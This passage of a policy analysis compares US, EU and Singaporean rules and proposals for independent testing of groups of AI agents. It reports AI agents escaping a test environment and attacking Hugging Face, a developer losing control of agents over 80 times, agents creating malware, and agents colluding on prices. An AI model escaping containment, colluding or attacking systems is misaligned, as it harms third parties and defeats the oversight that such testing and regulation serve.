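California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises their common approach as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a test procedure into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to let outsiders choose the procedure.

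California's SB 53, the first of these laws, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, and the report must disclose how far outsiders were involved. SB 53 doesn't require developers to involve outsiders, but a developer that involved none must disclose that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

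SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules for models in one respect. It requires developers to address catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own frontier models and to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments. OpenAI's research model would not have been exempt merely because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Under SB 53, a single incident counts as catastrophic only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report some forms of deception by a model even if no one is injured, but they may not have to report an attack by hundreds of agents that harms only computer systems. The law doesn't specifically require developers to study how agents interact.

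*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step and think California also needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". This kind of verification depends on what a company claims, so a government body will learn nothing about groups of agents from verifying a framework that makes no claims about them.

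New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same family of laws, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues trace to SB 53. An audit requirement can make such a law considerably stricter, since a company is more likely to keep promises that someone else checks. But if the auditor only checks whether the company follows the company's own framework, the company still decides whether anyone tests its agents together.

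Two other California bills concern those who assess AI systems and developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 provided for the state to recognise private bodies that could certify developers who volunteered. The 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, so that the public could look them up and report misconduct. Either system would help a state that wanted to require independent tests, because the state would need to know whose tests to accept. Neither version required developers to submit multi-agent systems for outside assessment.

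### California's lawsuit over the July attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Both claims are based on general law that predates any regulation of frontier AI, not on a duty to test. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Claims under its "unlawful" branch can rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant.

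California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state's nuisance claim is that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the attorney general's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

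OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the incident and to stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

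The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations quite differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state's other requests could matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, which could in principle include outside tests.

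If the state wins, developers will have a reason to test groups of agents even if no statute requires it. But they would have to guess what testing a court will later consider adequate, and a lawsuit comes only after the harm. The agents in this case escaped during an evaluation, which also complicates the argument for compulsory tests. A law that requires developers to test large numbers of capable agents together should also require proper containment, because otherwise the tests may cause the incidents they are meant to prevent.

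### Voluntary arrangements in the United States and Singapore

The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days, but they can decline, and the order creates no mandatory licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, also works under voluntary agreements. Thirty days is about 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code, so government testers could do serious work in that time, perhaps including tests of groups of agents.

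On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. The auditor might examine how a company tests its agents, or might only check that the internal controls exist. A company that signs such a promise and publicly says it is keeping it could still face a claim that it misled people, similar to California's current claim against OpenAI.

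Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* addresses the problem more directly. As Nugteren notes, it recognises that risks can arise at the level of the whole system when agents interact, and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. It is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

### Which regimes require an independent test of a group

None of these regimes requires an independent test of a group of agents. Article 92 of the AI Act could lead to one if the AI Office chose to use its power, because experts with access to a model could run many copies of it together. But access to one developer's model wouldn't give them access to other companies' agents. The high-risk rules may require tests of certain groups of agents, though the provider would usually do the testing itself. In the table, "provider" and "developer" both mean the company with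 the duty.

| Regime | What it covers | Who tests or checks | When | Duty to examine interaction | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and the Code | Models with systemic risk | The developer, plus outsiders under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | Before release, with later updates | Partial: the Code lists collusion, conflict and miscoordination as possible sources of risk | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |
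| EU Article 92 | General-purpose models | The AI Office or its independent experts | When the AI Office decides | None specified | Fines for refusing access |
| EU high-risk rules | Systems, including some linked agents under the draft guidelines | Usually the provider | From December 2027 or August 2028, before release and during use | Yes, in monitoring after release where relevant | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
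| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers' safety frameworks and incidents | Mainly the developer, with state oversight | Already in force in California; from January 2027 in New York | None among their main duties | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Frontier models | The federal government, if the developer agrees | For up to 30 days | None | None for declining |
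| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | An external auditor | As the companies arrange | None that anyone can enforce | None |
| Singapore's framework | Systems of agents | The companies that follow it | During development and use | Guidance only | None |

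## Proposals to make testing compulsory

Several proposals would fill part of this gap. The policy papers that deal directly with interaction between agents carry little force. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the US Congress with the most developed system of outside assessment, would impose heavy penalties, but its definitions and rules for assessors do not mention groups of agents. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills described here.

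### Proposals that deal with interaction

Nugteren comes closest to proposing a mandate for group tests. She recommends that the European Commission require interaction-focused testing of high-risk systems and general-purpose models wherever multi-agent deployment is foreseeable. The tests would check for emergent coordination, include hostile interactions and use multi-provider sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents from several companies can interact. In the hardware marketplace, the manufacturer and its suppliers would each put their own agents into the sandbox, so nobody would have to build imitation sellers that might be unrealistic.

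She would accept tests that cover a range of interactions, including competition and conflicting instructions, instead of tests with every possible partner. The companies that build and use the finished system would do most of the testing, because they can see where it runs. The model's developer would document what it knows about how the model interacts with other agents, and would have to state if nobody had tested this.

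That statement would cost almost nothing, and it would give the shop company useful information before it used several copies of a model on its payment system. But a developer might also choose to add that one sentence to the small print rather than spend months on testing. Nugteren's separate testing requirement guards against this only where multi-agent use is foreseeable, so a developer reluctant to test would argue that it wasn't.

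The requirement would also be weaker than it sounds. Nugteren wants to deliver it through Commission guidance, technical standards and more expertise in the AI Office, which is quicker than amending the AI Act. But the legal duty would still come from Articles 9 and 55, and a court might find that they don't require such testing. Outsiders would not necessarily run the tests either, since her brief mentions third parties mainly as certifiers of facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use.

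Her most far-reaching suggestion is that the Commission consider adding agents above some level of autonomy or capability to the Act's high-risk list. Depending on the level it chose, the duty to test could then cover groups like the shop's agents, which serve no high-risk purpose today.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on cooperation between AI systems, held a workshop with the Brookings Institution in Paris in 2026 and published the resulting memo that September. The Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action, one of which is to develop evaluations and sandboxes that test agents as they interact, including for conflict and collusion. The Foundation's summary mentions no duty to run these tests. It places measures to put pressure on companies under a separate heading, "Incentivise", which covers liability, insurance and procurement standards.

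Those incentives could lead to a lot of testing. An insurer might refuse to cover the payment job until somebody had tested the agents together, and a government might refuse to buy systems without such a test. But an evaluation inside a laboratory, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, has no customer to set conditions, although liability would still apply.

The Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation, has made the most direct case against certifying agents one at a time. In March 2026 it responded to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, which had asked for advice on securing AI agents. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues that a framework that certifies only individual components will approve systems whose agents each comply but cause harm together. His main example is Moltbook, a social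 network for AI agents, where agents invented a "religion", hired people and created malware, none of which any designer intended.

Moltbook was an uncontrolled episode, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on pricing and private channels. Mallah overstates the case when he writes that the security of a group "cannot be inferred" from the properties of its components, because Yu and colleagues' tests of individual agents predicted fairly well how errors would spread.

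Mallah is firmer than Nugteren about independence. He wants people with no commercial interest in a system's deployment to identify its risks. The intensity of the assessment would depend on the agents' autonomy and authority, the harm they could cause and where they run. A research assistant that can only read files would get a light assessment, while a group of agents that can make payments would get a much heavier one.

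A testing requirement would be hard to enforce today because no validated method exists for predicting or detecting emergent behaviour in groups of AI agents. Mallah puts measuring this behaviour at the top of his research priorities for that reason. Another obstacle is that NIST writes guidelines, not laws. Mallah wants incident reporting and lists of a system's components to be compulsory, but he relies mainly on liability and federal purchasing to get companies to adopt the security practices.

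### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. The bill places developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The bill's revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

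| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; send it regular summaries of risks from internal use |
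| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed assessor for continuing assessment |

A developer must meet both financial conditions to enter a tier. One that spent $12 billion over three years and took in only $4 billion would need an annual audit but not a licensed assessor.

The annual audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If those requirements included interaction between agents, every large developer would have to address it, and an auditor would check whether the developer had done so.

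The licensed assessors for the top tier are called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, along with its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The developer then chooses an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

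An IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. If the IVO learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must report it within seven days.

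The bill would require developers to undergo an assessment, which it defines as a review of their framework and practices. This doesn't have to include a test, so an IVO could in principle just read the developer's own test results and interview staff. Congress would be leaving the decision on whether to require testing to the Under Secretary, who might refuse to license an organisation with such a thin plan and could require testing in the minimum standards for assessments.

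The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for a developer that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access or neglects its reports. The text contains no equivalent penalty for a developer that declines to follow the IVO's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The regulations on IVOs must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether this phrase refers to developers or IVOs.

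The strongest sanction is an emergency order. If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, even without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary needs a new finding to renew a final order. Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

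The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment. Existing developers then have a year to retain an assessor, starting when the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the same day as the rules, an existing developer could wait until about 18 months after enactment to retain one.

### Whether the bill reaches groups of agents

Under the FRONTIER Act, all of an IVO's duties apply to catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from their release. OpenAI's research model would be within an IVO's remit if it passed the computing threshold, even though it may fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model.

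The bill would also have required OpenAI to report more than SB 53 does, because the bill treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, so it would probably have had until 23 July to report the incident to the Under Secretary.

Agents are harder to cover under the FRONTIER Act because it regulates models and their developers. The shop company has trained no model, so it would have no duties however many agents it connected. The company that sold it the model would have duties, but might know nothing about how the shop had arranged its agents.

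Testing is more likely to cover a developer's own groups of agents. "Catastrophic risk" includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. An attack by 700 agents running on one model could plausibly count as "a single incident involving a frontier model". An IVO that took the July attack seriously would want to know what the developer's agents do when they find one another, and it could hire a specialist subcontractor to find out.

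The definition works less well when the agents run on models from different companies. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". If a pair like the one in Jones and colleagues' experiment caused a disaster, the developer of the model that wrote only secure programs could argue that its contribution wasn't material, and its IVO might never have examined the combination. The definition also doesn't cover price collusion, because that doesn't involve a weapon, a cyberattack, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control.

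Two provisions could nevertheless lead to group tests without changing the text. A developer has to reassess a model after a "substantial modification", which can include a new feature. Software that lets one agent direct a hundred others might qualify, depending on criteria that the Under Secretary would write. The Secretary's emergency orders can also apply to particular uses or depend on particular safeguards. An order could therefore allow a developer to run a model alone but not to run thousands of copies without proper isolation.

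### Supporters, opponents and prospects

The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presents it as a way to concentrate oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, with one national standard and clear rules for companies. In a paper on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private assessors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". State attorneys general could help enforce the law, so its success wouldn't depend on federal officials alone. In a statement published by Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

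OpenAI, which would almost certainly be in the top tier, backs the bill. Some advocates who disliked the June draft also came to support it. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser still wanted improvements but called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date".

Most of the opposition has been to preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress demanding that it remove that provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The narrower July bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets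 the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The bill would leave states free to regulate companies that deploy or use AI. A state could still require the shop company to have its agents tested together, but it probably could not require this of the model's developer. This exception is important for groups of agents because the company that connects them may be the only one that can test them together.

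The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the preemption would take effect at once, while the market for assessors would take years to develop. The preemption also has no expiry date. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, gave a similar warning about the order of steps in a federal framework, since the evaluation methods and certified assessors "do not yet exist". The objection is especially strong for group tests, given Mallah's view that nobody has a validated method for detecting emergent coordination. States might lose the power to require such tests long before any federal assessor could carry them out.

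On 19 November, Trahan published a revised section-by-section summary that largely meets this objection. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and that could be difficult if, say, a state required tests of groups of agents but had weaker penalties than the federal law.

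The revision would also extend incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports these changes, citing Politico. Developers may well use groups of agents for that work, so an audit could examine some of them, but none of the reported changes specifically addresses interaction between agents. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted new language on containment after the attack on Hugging Face. Such language might make it safer to test agents in groups, whether or not the final bill required such tests.

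Industry groups care more about having a uniform rule than about its content. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He warned that conflicting state laws are especially costly for small businesses. That is a reasonable concern about state AI laws in general, but it has little bearing on a duty that applies only to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them.

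The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. Its June executive order and September accord are voluntary, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. In February the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI. The bill would have required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but not outside testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An administration that objects to those duties seems unlikely to welcome licensed assessors, although it may have objected partly because the bill was a state regulation.

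The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of that month, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

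Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can bring a bill forward in either chamber, but they are short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. They are much further from the two-thirds majorities needed to override a president's veto, which are 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member takes part. Without Obernolte, Trahan's version might protect state laws better but be harder to get past the Senate and the president.

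### Testing by the government, and other bills

Other bills would have the government do the testing itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A developer that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day. The American AI Security Act, a proposal from November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review models before deployment.

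An IVO works for one developer at a time and has a right to access only that developer's systems. A federal department with access to several companies' models would have a clear advantage in testing groups of agents, because it could run the companies' agents against one another in the same sandbox. But neither proposal focuses on such tests, and a rule that takes effect at deployment would not have stopped the July attack, which came mostly from agents running on an unreleased model.

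Crowell & Moring list many more proposals. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a NIST-led process to test and verify models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

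Some of the bills on the list deal with agents, but they rely on liability or standards. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would let people sue the operators and developers of agents that hack into computer systems. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for how organisations use agents securely. Gottheimer's bill comes closer to the shop company's situation than the FRONTIER Act does, because it focuses on the organisation that uses the agents. A legislature could require an outsider to test groups of agents against NIST's standards, but neither bill does this.

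The table compares the proposals whose terms are specific enough to set side by side.

| Proposal | Who has the duty | What is assessed | Tester | Timing | Sanction | Coverage of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nugteren | Providers and users of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models | Behaviour of agents when they interact | Mainly the companies | Before release | Existing AI Act fines, if the law stretches that far | Direct, including agents from several companies |
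| Cooperative AI Foundation | No specific party | Behaviour of agents when they interact | Open | Open | Pressure from liability, insurance and procurement | Direct |
| Mallah | Organisations that follow NIST's guidelines | Whole systems of agents | People with no commercial interest in deployment | Before deployment, with monitoring afterwards | None in the guidelines; liability and procurement | Direct |
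| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Outside auditor | Every year | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Only if the framework covers it |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers | Framework, governance and safeguards, including for internal use | Licensed IVO | At least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Possible but not required |
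| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Advanced AI systems | Department of Energy | Before deployment | At least $1 million per day; no deployment | No specific duty |

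## Deciding which systems must be tested

A law can identify a model fairly easily because a model has a developer and a measurable training run, but a group of agents has no training run of its own. The shop's orchestrator starts and stops workers as the job requires, so a group may be gone within an hour. In the hardware marketplace, the agents belong to many companies, and nobody owns the whole group. Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are temporary and that an operator can run many separate instances of one design.

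A law could handle changing membership by covering a group's design rather than its members. The shop might register that its orchestrator can start at most 20 workers of three kinds, on two named models, with access to the code and the database but not to live payments. Every group within those limits would count as the same system. This works less well in a marketplace, where each owner chooses its own design.

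The law would still need a trigger, a measurable feature that determines whether a system must be tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what deserves more scrutiny and what regulators can measure. That compromise is harder to reach for groups of agents, because the easiest features to measure are those of a model or a company, rather than of the group.

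### Training computation and company size

The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while US proposals mostly use 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and it gives a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

Regulators largely have to trust the developer's compute figure, because no regime has an independent technical way to check it (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The figure also depends on the counting rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether it should include the computation used to generate training data, or a run that failed and restarted from an earlier point. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can leave out substantial parts of the process if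 the rules cover only the final run and ignore discarded work.

Companies can also stay under a threshold without misreporting anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways that earlier researchers identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. They doubt that hundreds of such models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

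A fixed threshold also covers more and more models over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, frontier training computation doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier would be one sixty-fourth of the frontier in three years.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year. Accountants can check spending, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. This trigger is also especially useful for groups of agents because the duty falls on the company. The law can cover everything the company runs, including unreleased models, without anyone first having to decide whether a group of agents is one system or many.

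A developer might try to avoid the trigger by moving spending to a related company, so the law should count affiliates' spending together, as the FRONTIER Act does. A bigger weakness is that the trigger can miss a firm that runs a dangerous group of agents on rented or downloaded models, because such a firm may spend very little on research. The trigger also doesn't identify which of a large developer's many groups an outsider should test.

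### Computation while running and the number of agents

A law could instead base the testing requirement on how much computation a system uses while it runs, known as inference. Much of the necessary record-keeping already exists. Ansari examined four major providers and found that all of them record the tokens used in each request and link requests to a customer's account. But these records are reliable only if the company running the system cooperates. A customer can split its work among several accounts, and a regulator can't get records from providers when someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware.

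Some proposals for international agreements already set thresholds for processing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements. One would require licensing or monitoring above 10¹⁷ operations per second, another above 10¹⁸, and a third above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers.

These limits are a poor fit for groups of agents. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token and each agent produces 50 tokens a second. One agent needs 10¹³ operations per second, and 1,000 agents need 10¹⁶, a tenth of the 10¹⁷ limit. The figure would be higher if the agents read long documents, and the operator would need spare capacity because chips rarely run at full speed. The 16-chip limit would probably cover this group, but it would also cover many harmless services and university laboratories.

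*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference computation by adding their logarithms, with a weight on each. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another model's computation gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much when it runs. This might work for a single hard task. But the total is a poor measure of capability for a group of agents, since a thousand agents answering unrelated customer questions would use as much computation as a thousand attacking one target.

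Counting agents is simpler, because an operator can check from its logs whether it ever runs more than, say, 500 at once. But an operator that wanted to avoid testing could run 499, or have one agent do the work of ten in sequence. The law must also define which agents to count together. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation in July, so a law that counted only agents connected on purpose would have treated them as tens of thousands of separate systems. It would be safer to count every agent that an operator runs on shared infrastructure, but that would also cover a bank with 2,000 customer-service agents that never affect one another, so the count needs to be combined with another trigger.

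### Autonomy, contact with other agents, and domain

What the agents can do without permission is a natural candidate for that other trigger. Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo (2025) propose a "Risk Jump", in which a highly autonomous system would automatically count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, whatever its purpose. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but doesn't want regulators to treat autonomy as simply present or absent. She would consider whether agents act only when prompted or can start something long after the original instruction, and how sensitive their tools are, since an agent that can only use a search engine is very different from one that can move money.

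An inspector can verify much of this by reading the agents' permissions and checking which actions need a human's approval. An operator could get around the rule by having an employee approve hundreds of actions a day without reading them. It could also divide the sensitive tools among several agents so that no single agent looks powerful, although together they can do as much as before. The law should therefore require the tools of all agents that can reach one another to be counted together.

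Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. This is a strong objection to a trigger based on observed behaviour, such as how often agents break rules without prompting, but a much weaker one to a trigger based on permissions, because the operator has to set those anyway.

Nugteren proposes interaction-focused tests when an agent's contact with other agents is foreseeable. A published Agent2Agent card is good evidence that an operator expects such contact. Without one, the operator might claim that it built the agent only for human customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a similar claim about high-risk uses would fail under the European Commission's draft guidelines if the provider's other materials make those uses reasonably foreseeable, even if its terms of service exclude them. The more serious problem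 is that almost any agent that reads email or browses the web may soon meet another agent, so the foreseeability condition could cover nearly everything.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's high-risk rules depend mainly on a system's domain, not its architecture, so the same rules apply to a recruitment system whether it has three agents or three thousand. Regulators can check the domain from marketing materials, instructions and actual use. Domain-based rules can also cover unexpected activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

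### Four systems under six triggers

The triggers can give very different answers about the same system. Consider four invented cases:

- A developer that spends $4 billion a year runs 1,000 copies of an unreleased model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. They write and run research code without asking for approval.
- A retailer uses three agents to collect, summarise and rank job applications. Each runs on a different provider's model, all trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a manager approves every shortlist.
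- In an online marketplace, 600 companies' agents negotiate and pay for computer hardware. They run on many different models.
- A start-up that spends $30 million a year runs 5,000 agents to find and test security holes in its customers' software. It downloaded the models, each trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Trigger | 1,000 internal copies | Hiring workflow | Marketplace | 5,000 agents on smaller models |
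|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes for each model, but not for the workflow | Some of the models | No, although the models exceed the EU's 10²⁵ |
| Spending above $1 billion a year on AI development | Yes | The model providers, but not the retailer | A few model providers at most | Not the start-up |
| More than 500 agents at once | Yes | No | Yes for the whole market, no for each owner | Yes |
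| High autonomy and sensitive tools | Yes | Probably not, if the manager's review is real | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseeable contact with other parties' agents | No | Only if applicants use agents | Yes | Unlikely |
| Domain on the EU's high-risk list | No | Yes | No | No |

No single trigger clearly covers all four systems. Autonomy and domain together do, but they would also cover the shop's payment job and many other small groups of agents. Requiring both autonomy and a minimum number of agents would exclude the shop but still cover the developer and the start-up. It would cover the marketplace only if the law counted all the agents there together.

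A system can technically trigger a testing rule without anyone testing the system as a whole. In the hiring workflow, all three models exceed the training threshold, so each provider has to test its own model. No provider has to test the three agents together, and the providers may not even know the workflow exists.

### Capability added after training

The start-up escapes the first two triggers because they don't measure what it added to the models. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of gap is growing. They identify three ways a system can improve without a better base model. "Inference gain" comes from using more computation at run time, "systems gain" from tools, scaffolding or several agents working together, and "asset gain" from restricted resources such as classified data.

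Model-based rules depend on developers being able to find out, before release, what their models can do, but outsiders keep finding better scaffolding afterwards. Scaffolding costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy it once the method is public. More capable base models also allow more elaborate systems, so developers will find it harder to anticipate what others build. Widespread use could produce what Goemans and colleagues call a "collective capability", which nobody can predict from the model alone.

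With a new way of combining many attempts at an answer, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results show that extra inference can close a gap between models on benchmarks, but not that 5,000 agents on small models could carry out something like the July attack.

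Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the main counter-argument, that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve. Many of the best-known examples of systems gain used models at or near the frontier, and nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on OpenAI's research model. The counter-argument also fits Kim, Gu and colleagues' finding that a group's advantage can disappear as the underlying model improves, although Goemans and colleagues expect complex systems to benefit more from better models. They reply that more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of capability even if the most capable systems still need the best models. They want other rules to complement model-based ones. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved to the companies that build on its models, but this doesn't affect whether the argument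 is sound.

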